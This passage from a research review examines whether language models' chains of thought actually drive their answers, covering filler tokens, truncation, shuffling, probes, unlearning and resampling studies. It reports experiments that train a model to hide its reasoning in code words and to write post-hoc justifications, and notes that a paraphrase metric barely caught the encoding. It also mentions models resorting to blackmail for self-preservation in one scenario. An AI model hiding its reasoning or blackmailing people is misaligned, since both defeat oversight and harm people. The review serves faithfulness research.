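How much a model gains from filler also depends on its training. Developers train models extensively to use written reasoning but, as far as outsiders know, not to use counting. Pfau and colleagues' small models got no benefit from filler until they were trained on the right examples, and then got nearly the full benefit of reasoning. The 13% therefore measures how well Opus 4.5 uses filler, and a model trained differently might gain more from the same number of passes.

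Some of the remaining gain may also come from reasoning that states the answer just before the model has to give it. Part of the gain has no single source. When a model reads "120" and produces "187", it needs both the written number and a further forward pass to use it. Without either one, that step would have no benefit, so there is no correct way to divide the benefit between them.

The 13% may also overstate the role of computation if filler helps for some other reason. To test this, researchers have looked at what happens inside the network while it processes filler.

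### What the network does with filler

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one task, the models had to work out a result from a starting value and further values defined in terms of it. With filler between the question and the answer, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question did not help on any of the tasks.

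The researchers then translated the network's internal state at each filler token into the word or number it most resembled. For a question such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the first atomic number appeared at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both atomic numbers usually still appeared, but the sum did not.

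A number may be present in the network without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the internal state at 100 dots from one question into the other. The model then gave the answer to the question the state came from 13% of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of likely tokens. The state at the dots must therefore contain information about the specific question, which the model uses to produce its answer.

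With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as in an immediate answer, but spread over the dots. When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The computation with filler did not look like step-by-step reasoning, which fits the theory that filler lets a network do more computation in parallel but does not let it carry out a longer sequence of steps.

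Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found large differences between models. They gave 13 models problems with several nested arithmetic operations and multiplications of four-digit numbers, with and without counting to 100. Some of the results are below, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
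|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

The type of filler mattered as well. Qwen3-235B gained nothing from counting here, but other fillers helped it with multiplication. The fillers that hurt it most with no examples in the prompt helped it most with ten. Lists of animals or fruits lowered another model's multiplication score, that of Qwen3.5-397B, from about 90% to almost zero because it began writing long answers instead of short ones. That failure comes from the format of the reply and has little to do with computation.

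Baherwani and colleagues showed directly that filler can help without doing any work on the problem. They blocked the filler tokens from drawing on anything before them, including the question, and the gain on multiplication without examples remained. The filler had no access to the two numbers, so it must have helped in some way other than multiplying them, perhaps by shifting the positions of the tokens or changing how the network distributes its attention. Brauer and colleagues' results show that filler does carry question-specific computation in other cases. A gain from filler alone therefore does not show whether the filler carried such computation.

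### Cutting and rewriting the reasoning

Another approach is to damage the model's own reasoning in a controlled way. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with three further tests on the same eight sets of questions. Each chain of reasoning was about four sentences long.

In the truncation test, a chain was cut after each sentence in turn, and the model was asked for the answer each time. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to introduce an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The inserted error changed 24% to 20%. The model used the wrong figure, calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and chose a wrong option.

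For both tests, Lanham and colleagues report how often the answer differed from the answer the model gave after the full, unaltered chain, averaged over all positions of the cut or the error.

| Test set | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Answer changed by truncation | Answer changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 → 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 → 43% | 26% | 31% |
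| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 → 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 → 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model gave nearly the same answers on ARC Easy however its reasoning was altered, but its answers on AQuA depended heavily on the reasoning. LogiQA shows why such tests can't replace a comparison of success rates. The reasoning often changed the model's answer there, yet accuracy rose by only one point, so it must have made almost as many correct answers wrong as wrong answers correct.

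The paraphrase test checked whether the wording carried hidden information. Another model, which could not see the question, reworded the beginning of a chain, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed close to its usual level on almost all the tests, so the exact wording was probably not what made the reasoning useful.

Lanham and colleagues did not paraphrase whole chains because the final sentences almost always state the answer. A paraphrase would have kept it, so the test would have shown nothing. The same problem affects the truncation results. On AQuA, the model rarely reached its eventual answer until it was given the last two sentences. Those sentences may contain the decisive calculation, but they also state the model's answer.

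### Shuffled reasoning

If a model follows an argument from step to step, changing the order of the steps should confuse it. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write reasoning for a question, then gave that reasoning, intact or shuffled, to a model that had to answer. They tested eight combinations of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The results below are from one combination, tested on 1,500 questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

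| Text before the answer | Accuracy | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 0% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 57% |
| Pieces of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 83% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 98% |
| Original reasoning | 84.2% | 100% |

The order of sentences in the prefix hardly mattered. More surprisingly, shuffling the individual words still preserved more than half of the gain. On hard math problems, word order mattered more for the same combination of models. Shuffled single words preserved 41% of the gain and shuffled three-word pieces preserved 75%, probably because a calculation depends on which number is next to which operator.

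Wang and Wei tested several simple explanations. Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no gain, so general information about the subject was not enough. Removing every sentence that announced the answer did not measurably change accuracy on MMLU-Pro and a medical test, and lowered it by about half a point on LogiQA. Removing more and more text from the end lowered accuracy gradually, without the sudden drop expected if everything depended on the conclusion. Replacing words from the correct option with words from a wrong one also reduced accuracy, but the model chose that wrong option only 6% to 8% of the time.

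Wang and Wei conclude that a finished piece of reasoning helps a model that reads it mainly through its words and short phrases. The model that wrote the reasoning, however, may have needed each result to reach the next. Shuffling the finished text doesn't test this, because all the results are still there. The raspberry lines contain 120 and 187 in any order, but a model that had to write 187 before 120 might have got 187 wrong.

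Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran similar tests with harder questions and gave each model its own reasoning to read. To make the model answer immediately, they ended the prompt with a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2025 and on CodeElo, a set of programming problems.

| | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
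|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, no reasoning | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME, original reasoning | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| AIME, lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| AIME, words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| AIME, tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| CodeElo, original reasoning | 55.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| CodeElo, lines shuffled | 46.3 | 43.4 | 61.0 |
| CodeElo, words shuffled | 0.3 | 31.1 | 27.2 |

Shuffling the lines lowered scores by less than half a point on AIME, which is the figure given in the paper's summary, but by between 2 and 10 points on the programming problems.

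Shuffling the words did not reduce DeepSeek's accuracy on competition problems, probably because the model could still pick out the answer. It is hard to believe that it reconstructed the solutions from loose words. An AIME answer is a single whole number, which stays intact when words are shuffled but can be broken up when tokens are. Other results in the paper support this explanation. Masking all digits in the math reasoning reduced accuracy to zero, while masking all letters raised it by 4.7 points. Chen and colleagues also list the answer among the parts the model needs. The model does not simply pick the most frequent number, since inserting sentences with a false answer three times as often as the true one appeared left accuracy unchanged. A program spans many words, so shuffling them scrambles it, which would explain why accuracy fell so much more on CodeElo.

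The choice of prompt also made a large difference. Given no reasoning, DeepSeek solved 46.3% of the AIME problems when it could write freely and none when it had to complete "Thus, the answer is". A model that can write freely after a damaged chain can restart its reasoning, and we can then learn little about the damaged text from its success.

### Copying the stated answer

Many chains end with a sentence like "So the answer is 187". In an ordinary run, this sentence does not distort the average effect, because the model had to find 187 before writing it. Suppose a model solves the raspberry problem half the time when it answers at once. If it instead writes its immediate guess into the prefix and then copies that guess as its answer, it is still right half the time, so the reasoning effect is zero.

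But a researcher who keeps only the prefixes that give 187 sees a gain of about 50 points, although no reasoning has taken place. Using a correct prefix from an answer key or a stronger model is misleading in the same way.

Leakage also distorts tests meant to locate the important steps in a chain. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, reference solutions to GSM8K problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". He divided each solution into thirds and introduced errors into one third at a time, for example by swapping plus for minus or raising each number by one.

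With the original solutions, the model answered 97% of the problems correctly. Errors in the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but errors in the last third reduced it to 21%. Most of this drop came from the answer line, which was in the last third and which the errors had also changed, for example from 24 to 25. When Garcia removed this line and kept all the other steps, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

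In another experiment with the same model, he combined correct and faulty reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Faulty reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer line clearly had the larger influence, but the reasoning also mattered. Correct reasoning added 38 points when the answer line was wrong and only 5 when it was right, because there was then little left to gain. The share of the success credited to the reasoning therefore depends on what the answer line already provides.

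The position of the stated answer mattered too. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer in 59% of cases when the answer appeared at the end of the reasoning, and in 2% when it appeared in a header before the question.

Larger models were harder to mislead. When given correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B did so 1% of the time. Qwen 2.5-32B also solved every problem when the reasoning contained no answer line. Today's leading models are far larger and are probably also hard to mislead this way. However, a model that rejects a wrong answer because it doesn't fit the steps may still copy a correct one without repeating the calculation.

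Garcia also tested what the steps do while the model is writing, by stopping Qwen 2.5-3B at various points in its reasoning and asking for the answer. Accuracy was 1.5% before the first step, 2% after it, 14% after the second, 27% after the third and 56% after the complete chain. The model evidently needed the steps to find the answer, even though a model that reads a finished chain relies mostly on its last line.

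Garcia recommends three checks for any study that damages reasoning to see what matters:

- Measure how often the model succeeds from the question alone. If it does about as well without the chain, damage to the chain can't show much.
- Record where the chains state the answer.
- Damage the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all the results.

He also suggests repeating the test with the answer line removed, but text put in its place can cause errors of its own. When Garcia replaced the answer with "Let me verify this computation", Qwen 2.5-7B gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. Damaging the end of the chain then improved accuracy, because it disrupted the phrase.

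### Necessity, Paraphrasability and Substantivity

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) turns several of these tests into scores that a developer can calculate during training. The model first writes its reasoning and an answer. Let p be the probability of that answer after the original reasoning, and q its probability after a change to the reasoning. Each score uses a different change.

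| Score | Text before the answer when measuring q | Expected value for useful, readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No reasoning | Above 0 |
| Paraphrasability | The same reasoning in other words | About 0 |
| Substantivity | Reasoning of equal length about an unrelated task | Above 0 |

The formula for Necessity and Substantivity is

score = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Paraphrasability has the opposite sign:

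score = (log q − log p) / −(log p + log q)

All three scores lie between −1 and 1. A Paraphrasability score well below zero means that rewording the text makes the answer less likely, as it would if the model had hidden information in its choice of words. Substantivity compares the reasoning with filler, so a score near zero suggests that the model doesn't need the reasoning's content.

The scores do not measure how much reasoning improves the answers. They use the probability of the answer that the model gave, whether or not it was correct, so reasoning that talks a model into an error can score as highly as reasoning that saves it from one. The formula also removes the size of the change. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, then

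Necessity = (−0.105 + 1.204) / (0.105 + 1.204) = 1.099 / 1.309 ≈ 0.84

If p is 0.99 and q is 0.9, then

Necessity = (−0.010 + 0.105) / (0.010 + 0.105) ≈ 0.83

The two scores are practically equal, although the reasoning raised the probability by 0.6 in one case and by 0.09 in the other.

| With reasoning (p) | Without reasoning (q) | Difference | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
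| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. When success rates are near 100%, this ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the failure rates. Cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% scores nearly as high as cutting them from 10% to 1%, and both score higher than raising the success rate from 10% to 60%.

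Stating the answer in the reasoning can push Necessity close to its maximum. Suppose the reasoning ends with the answer and the model copies it with probability 0.9999. Even if the model would have given that answer 90% of the time without the reasoning, Necessity is 0.998. Paraphrasability has a related weakness, which Lanham and colleagues had avoided, because the method rewords the whole chain, including any statement of the answer.

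To test the scores, Liu and colleagues trained faults into OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open-weight reasoning model. They used three kinds of puzzle: making a string of zeros and ones alternate with as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. Another small model, Qwen3-4B, solved fewer than 20% of these puzzles without reasoning and more than 90% with it. They trained on 5,000 examples for each combination of puzzle and fault.

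- One version learned to write in code. In the grid puzzles, for instance, it wrote "minnow" for 1 and "shark" for 5.
- Another learned to write reasoning about an unrelated puzzle before giving the correct answer.
- A version meant to show post-hoc reasoning received the correct answer in the prompt and learned to write a plausible derivation of it.

They compared each version with the model before this training. As expected, Necessity fell for the post-hoc version and Substantivity fell for the one that wrote about unrelated puzzles. Paraphrasability also showed a difference for the version that wrote in code, but the effect was small and faded after early training. In a check with different ways of paraphrasing, this version's average scores were between −0.020 and −0.048. A score of −0.048 corresponds, for example, to a fall in an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.89.

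Some models may also get low values for q because the altered text is unlike anything in their training data, or because they detect edits to their reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar input can inflate the scores.

The result for post-hoc reasoning needs the most caution because, when the researchers measured q for this version, the prompt still contained the correct answer and an instruction not to reason. The model could copy the answer, so it did not need any reasoning. The test confirms that Necessity falls when an answer is available elsewhere in the text, but it does not show that the score can detect a model that has worked out the answer internally before it starts to write.

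## Whether the answer would have come anyway

A question can determine a model's answer by two routes. In the direct route, the network computes the answer internally from the question. In the text route, the question shapes the reasoning that the model writes, which then shapes the answer. Both routes can be active in the same run. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses a diagram of these routes to define its measures of how much a model relies on its chain of thought.

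### Direct and indirect effects

One way to separate the routes is to change the question and the text independently. Suppose the raspberry clusters hold 30 berries each instead of 20, so the right answer changes from 187 to 247. Researchers can then combine either question with the reasoning written for the other one, and record how often the model answers 247:

total effect = P(247 | new question, new text) − P(247 | old question, old text)

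direct effect = P(247 | new question, old text) − P(247 | old question, old text)

indirect effect = P(247 | old question, new text) − P(247 | old question, old text)

A model that always copies from the text has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1. These values are reversed for a model that always recalculates from the question. The two effects don't have to add up to the total effect. A model that refuses to answer whenever the question and the text disagree would have a total effect of 1, but direct and indirect effects of 0.

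The reasoning effect compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the written reasoning. It measures how much the reasoning adds to what the model can achieve by answering directly. It doesn't measure how much the written reasoning and the direct route each contribute when both are available.

### When both routes lead to the same answer

Suppose a model can add 120 and 67 internally, but it also writes "120 + 67 = 187" and reads its answer off that line. If a researcher deletes the line, the model adds the numbers internally and still answers 187. The deletion doesn't change the answer, even though the model had used the line.

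An effect of zero therefore does not show that the reasoning was idle. It shows that the model could manage without it.

The steps of a chain can also be redundant with one another. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that removed, paraphrased or otherwise altered one step at a time. Altering even an important step often left the answer unchanged, which the paper attributes to other steps containing the same information.

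Zhao, Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a step can contribute. In an "and" relation, the model needs both the step and the earlier steps, so corrupting either one changes the answer. In an "or" relation, either is enough. For example, corrupting a second calculation that confirms the first changes nothing as long as the first is intact. They therefore alter each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those corrupted too, and average the sizes of the two effects. A step that matters in only one of the two conditions can score at most 0.5.

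Most steps scored low even on this measure. For a Qwen-2.5 model on AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps decorative. But their test accounts for a step's redundancy with earlier steps, not with the direct route. The question stays intact throughout, so a step will look decorative if the model can recalculate the corrupted result from the question.

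A positive effect doesn't show that the model used every step. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the probability of each possible answer at the end of every reasoning step. In several families of reasoning models, the leading answer changed for a while and then settled, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The reasoning as a whole may still have been essential, even though the model could do without much of the text.

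### Decoding the answer before the reasoning starts

If a network's answer is fixed before it writes any reasoning, its internal state at that point should contain some information about the answer. Researchers look for this information with probes, simple classifiers that take the internal state as input. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* applied probes to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question.

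The probe used the network's state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning. Using 500 training questions, the researchers averaged the states that came before a "yes" answer and, separately, those that came before a "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe measures how closely the state for a new question points that way. The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were as follows.

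| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 75.2 → 87.0% | 1.000 |
| Logical deduction | 78.4 → 88.6% | 0.778 |
| Judging social behaviour | 87.0 → 86.4% | 0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 79.6 → 87.0% | 0.961 |

Across all five models, the probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning generally helped most. We would expect this if the models worked out those answers while writing.

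The anachronism row is harder to explain. The probe predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written a word, yet accuracy was 12 points higher with reasoning than without. The network's state may have contained a relevant concept, such as "impossible", that the model turned into the right answer more reliably when it reasoned. The prompts also differed, since the worked examples included reasoning in only one condition. In either case, when the model has to answer at once, it doesn't necessarily give the answer the probe can decode.

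To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers added it to the network's state at every token the model wrote, a technique called steering. Steering flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size, and by a large margin in the bigger models. In one example, it led a model to write that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and to answer accordingly. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct, but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from it.

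These flips show that the direction affects the answer, but not whether it does so through the reasoning. The researchers steered the answer tokens as well as the reasoning, so they may have changed the answer directly. They also had little success flipping the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

Two simpler tests on the same models show this redundancy. When the researchers replaced correct reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task. So the models often followed the written reasoning on that task, even though they could mostly answer the questions without it.

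Reasoning models can also show early traces of a decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied such models' decisions about whether to call an external tool, such as a search program. A probe could predict the choice with high confidence, sometimes before the model wrote its first reasoning token. Steering changed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote post-hoc reasoning, which justified the new choice after the model had internally settled on it.

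### Answers that appear only during the reasoning

Multi-step arithmetic gives a different result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", where every value is a single digit. They trained a separate probe for each variable at each token and layer.

Before the reasoning began, the best probe identified the final answer in 18% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. During the reasoning, this rose to between 93% and 100%. The intermediate value B was available beforehand in 29% to 67% of cases.

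Kudo and colleagues also copied internal states from a run on one problem into a run on another. After the model had written its reasoning, copying states from the later part of the reasoning changed the final answer, but copying states from the question did not. This test could also miss a direct route from the question to the answer, since the written reasoning already contained everything the model needed. But the probes had found little sign of the final answer before the reasoning began, so the model more likely got the answer from its written reasoning.

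When researchers probe a model in the middle of a chain, they can also mistake a candidate it is about to mention for its final answer. Just before a model writes a possible answer, its state has to contain that answer, even if the model is about to reject it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and one to predict its final answer. They used puzzles with several candidates and looked at the token just before the first mention of a wrong one. With Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing.

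The opposite pattern appeared with Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, where the final answer was easier to decode than the next mention of an answer. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed, so Han and colleagues could not identify the reason. A successful probe within the reasoning therefore doesn't by itself show when the model decided. This problem affects probes applied before the reasoning less, because the model isn't yet about to name an answer.

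### Replacing the network's record of the text

Researchers can also leave the text in place and replace the internal states that the network computes from it. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, ran the same question with and without reasoning, and copied states from the second run over the states of the reasoning tokens in the first. Let D_text be the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, and D_control the fall when they do the same to an equal number of random tokens outside the reasoning. Both count as zero if the probability rises. The influence of the text is then

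influence = max(0, D_text − D_control) / (D_text + D_control)

The paper calls 1 minus this number the bypass score. In a pilot with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the mean influence was 0.166. Among eight published items, the two factual questions scored 0, the three arithmetic problems scored between 0 and 0.13, and the three logic problems scored between 0 and 0.56. The paper concludes that answers often bypass the reasoning.

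Eight items are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the score is also hard to interpret. An influence of 0 can mean either that replacing the states of the text had no effect or that replacing random tokens had just as large an effect, as seems to have happened with one of the logic problems. Averaging over layers also hides strong effects. Four of the eight items reached an influence of 1 in some range of layers, including an arithmetic problem whose mean across layers was only 0.08.

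The reference answers were also very improbable to begin with. If the published figures are natural logarithms, the model would have produced the most likely one about once in 220,000 attempts and the least likely about once in 58 billion. The length of the reference strings may partly explain this. Still, a change in such a tiny probability is weak evidence of what the model would actually answer.

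### Unlearning a single step

If a model knows a fact, deleting a sentence that states it from the model's written reasoning doesn't remove the fact from the network. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore changed the network itself. They had four models write reasoning for multiple-choice questions, then split the reasoning into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less probable. They then asked this copy to answer the question without writing any reasoning.

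Unlearning at least one of the sentences changed the answer on 22% to 71% of the questions, depending on the model and the test set. Inserting a mistake into the text, as Lanham and colleagues did, changed fewer answers in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test set.

The researchers checked whether unlearning had damaged the models more generally. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points, and on average about 95% to 99% of answers to other questions from the same test set stayed the same. Some answers still change by chance, and at least one such change is more likely when the reasoning has more sentences. If each round of unlearning changes 2% of unrelated answers, a chain of five sentences would produce at least one change in about 10% of cases. Most of the reported rates are far above that.

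Tutek and colleagues see three possible explanations for an unchanged answer: the unlearning failed, the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or the model did not rely on the step. They therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. The first explanation probably accounts for some of the unchanged answers, because answers changed much more often when the unlearning had lowered the sentences' probability more.

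The experiment covers only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the reasoning effect is zero by construction. The altered model also answers without any reasoning text before its answer. A changed answer therefore shows that answering directly depends on knowledge that the sentence also expresses, not that writing the sentence helped.

### Schrödinger's CoT

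An experiment that alters a chain of thought may also alter how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They had it add pairs of three-digit numbers because a model may or may not need written steps for that task.

The researchers prepared 256 chains in a fixed format modelled on the way GPT-OSS-20B usually writes. For 111 + 435, the central part is

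111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The model then states the sum twice more before it gives the answer. In the first experiment, the researchers changed a digit in the input of one step and looked at what the model wrote next. If they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relies on this number should continue with 641, and one that doesn't should write 541. Averaged over five such steps, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it just had to copy the finished sum from the previous line, it followed the edit only about half the time.

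In the second experiment, the model could continue freely after the edit. Two annotators classified 60 continuations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified all 3,072.

| What the model did after the edit | 60, by hand | 3,072, by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an odd step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
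| Gave the right answer without regard to the error | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In the last two rows, the written reasoning seems to justify an answer the model already had. In the first row, the model corrects the inserted mistake and may well be using its text. An inserted-mistake test that records only the final answer would group all three together, because they all end in the right answer.

Kang and colleagues thought these results might mean that the model relies on its steps in ordinary runs but switches to another source when it meets a contradiction. They tested this on the second addition in the chain, where the model normally writes 541. The model followed a plain edit at this step only 21.1% of the time.

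The third experiment replaced the network's internal state for the number, one layer at a time, instead of changing the written digit. The replacement state came from another chain, in which the changed number was consistent with everything before it. The model mostly followed replacements made in layers 5 to 19, and mostly kept to the original result when they were made in earlier or later layers. The researchers infer that the early layers detect when a number contradicts what came before, and that the network then relies on it less. A replacement in the middle layers would then arrive after this check but before the network has fixed its result.

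The fourth experiment concerned attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in a transformer draws on each earlier one. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other additions and imposed them on the network while it processed the edited chains.

| Attention pattern | Followed the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| Taken from chains with an edit | 14.7% |
| Taken from chains without an edit | 73.3% |

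The model used the edited number more than three times as often when its attention was fixed to the pattern from an ordinary run. Imposing patterns from edited chains didn't have this effect, so the increase didn't come merely from using another run's pattern. Kang and colleagues conclude that intervening on a chain of thought can change the mechanism the intervention is meant to measure.

A result in the paper's appendix shows the same thing more simply. The number 511 appears twice in the chain, as the sum from one addition and the start of the next.

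| Edited number | Next sum matched the edit |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When the two copies of the number agree, the model uses them, even though the line "111 + 400" still shows that they are wrong. When they disagree, it mostly uses something else, probably the original question. Editing only one copy would suggest that the model hardly uses the number, while editing both would suggest that the model relies on it completely.

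### How far the claim reaches

The evidence is strong for this one step and weaker beyond it. The main experiments used one model, one easy task and chains in a standard format. With other prompts, and with a small DeepSeek model, most steps followed edits either nearly always or hardly ever. Imposing attention patterns from unedited chains generally made the model follow edits more often, but made it follow them less often at the step that first restates the sum. The researchers suspect that transplanted patterns also do some damage. Because freezing attention is an intervention too, the 73.3% figure does not measure how much the model relies on the number in ordinary runs.

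The answer probabilities show that the network often computes the original and the edited result at the same time. An edit changes how much weight each one gets, so "switching" may also be too strong a word.

The claim affects how to read other editing experiments. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in three models' reasoning and had the models continue from there. The models tended to ignore the altered steps on tasks that were easy for them and follow them on hard ones. They may not use their reasoning on easy tasks. They could also have used the original step and ignored only the altered one, because models are better at detecting a wrong step and working around it when a task is easy for them.

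The plain comparison with and without reasoning also changes how the model works out its answer, because a model that must answer at once may do calculations internally that it would otherwise have written out. This doesn't bias the reasoning effect as a measure of benefit, since people use models both ways in practice. The prompt also contains no altered text that the model might discount, although an empty reasoning block may be unfamiliar in other ways.

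The comparison doesn't show how the model reached its answer in the run with reasoning. In the earlier example, the model succeeds in 80% of cases with reasoning and 35% without. If reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model needed it in 45% of cases. In the 35% that it gets right either way, it may have taken its answer from the written reasoning always, sometimes or never. Under this assumption, the reasoning effect is a minimum for how often the written reasoning contributed to a correct answer.

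### Resampling natural reasoning

An alternative to editing is to let the model write a different step itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took ten hard math problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect chain for each. At every sentence, they had the model write the rest of the chain 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it. From the second group they kept the runs in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of the sentence is

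importance = D_KL[ p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | this sentence) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. It doesn't distinguish helpful sentences from harmful ones.

This is close to a randomised experiment. The text up to that point is the same in every run, so only the random choice of tokens determines which sentence comes next. The model writes every alternative itself, so any contradiction with the earlier text is one it could have produced anyway. This largely avoids the problem in the addition experiments. It also fits Macar and colleagues' finding that sentences from a researcher had much smaller effects than sentences the model had written at that point.

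Resampling gives different results from making the model answer immediately after each sentence. One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first headed for 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, declined over several sentences. In the thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. A forced answer at that point misses the improvement because the model has not yet done the calculation. Across all the chains, calculations looked most important when the model was forced to answer, while planning and reconsidering the approach looked most important under resampling. Once the model has a plan, the calculations often follow almost automatically.

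However, resampling doesn't remove redundancy. If the model leaves out an idea when a sentence is resampled, it may write that idea a few sentences later, so the original sentence seems not to matter. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully handle cases where the model can reach an answer in several ways or corrects an error later.

Macar and colleagues addressed part of this problem by resampling repeatedly until an idea no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the chain. They applied this to the scenario in which models resort to blackmail. All types of sentence had seemed about equally important before the correction, but afterwards sentences that set out a plan had larger effects than the others. Removing statements about self-preservation took about one to four resamplings and barely changed the outcome.

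The correction keeps only the chains in which an idea never returns, which means selecting them by what happened after the resampled sentence. Those chains may differ in other ways that also affect the outcome, so the comparison is no longer fully randomised. Removing every mention of a step from the text also doesn't prevent the network from computing the answer internally, if it can do so.

Resampling also works only where the model's reasoning varies. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model sometimes failed, and Macar and colleagues chose résumés on which its decisions were inconsistent. On easy questions, where the model is most likely to reach the answer anyway, its reasoning varies much less. A model that can add will continue "111 + 400 =" with 511 practically every time, and a hundred resamples would produce no alternative to compare it with.

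## Why an effect on success does not show faithfulness

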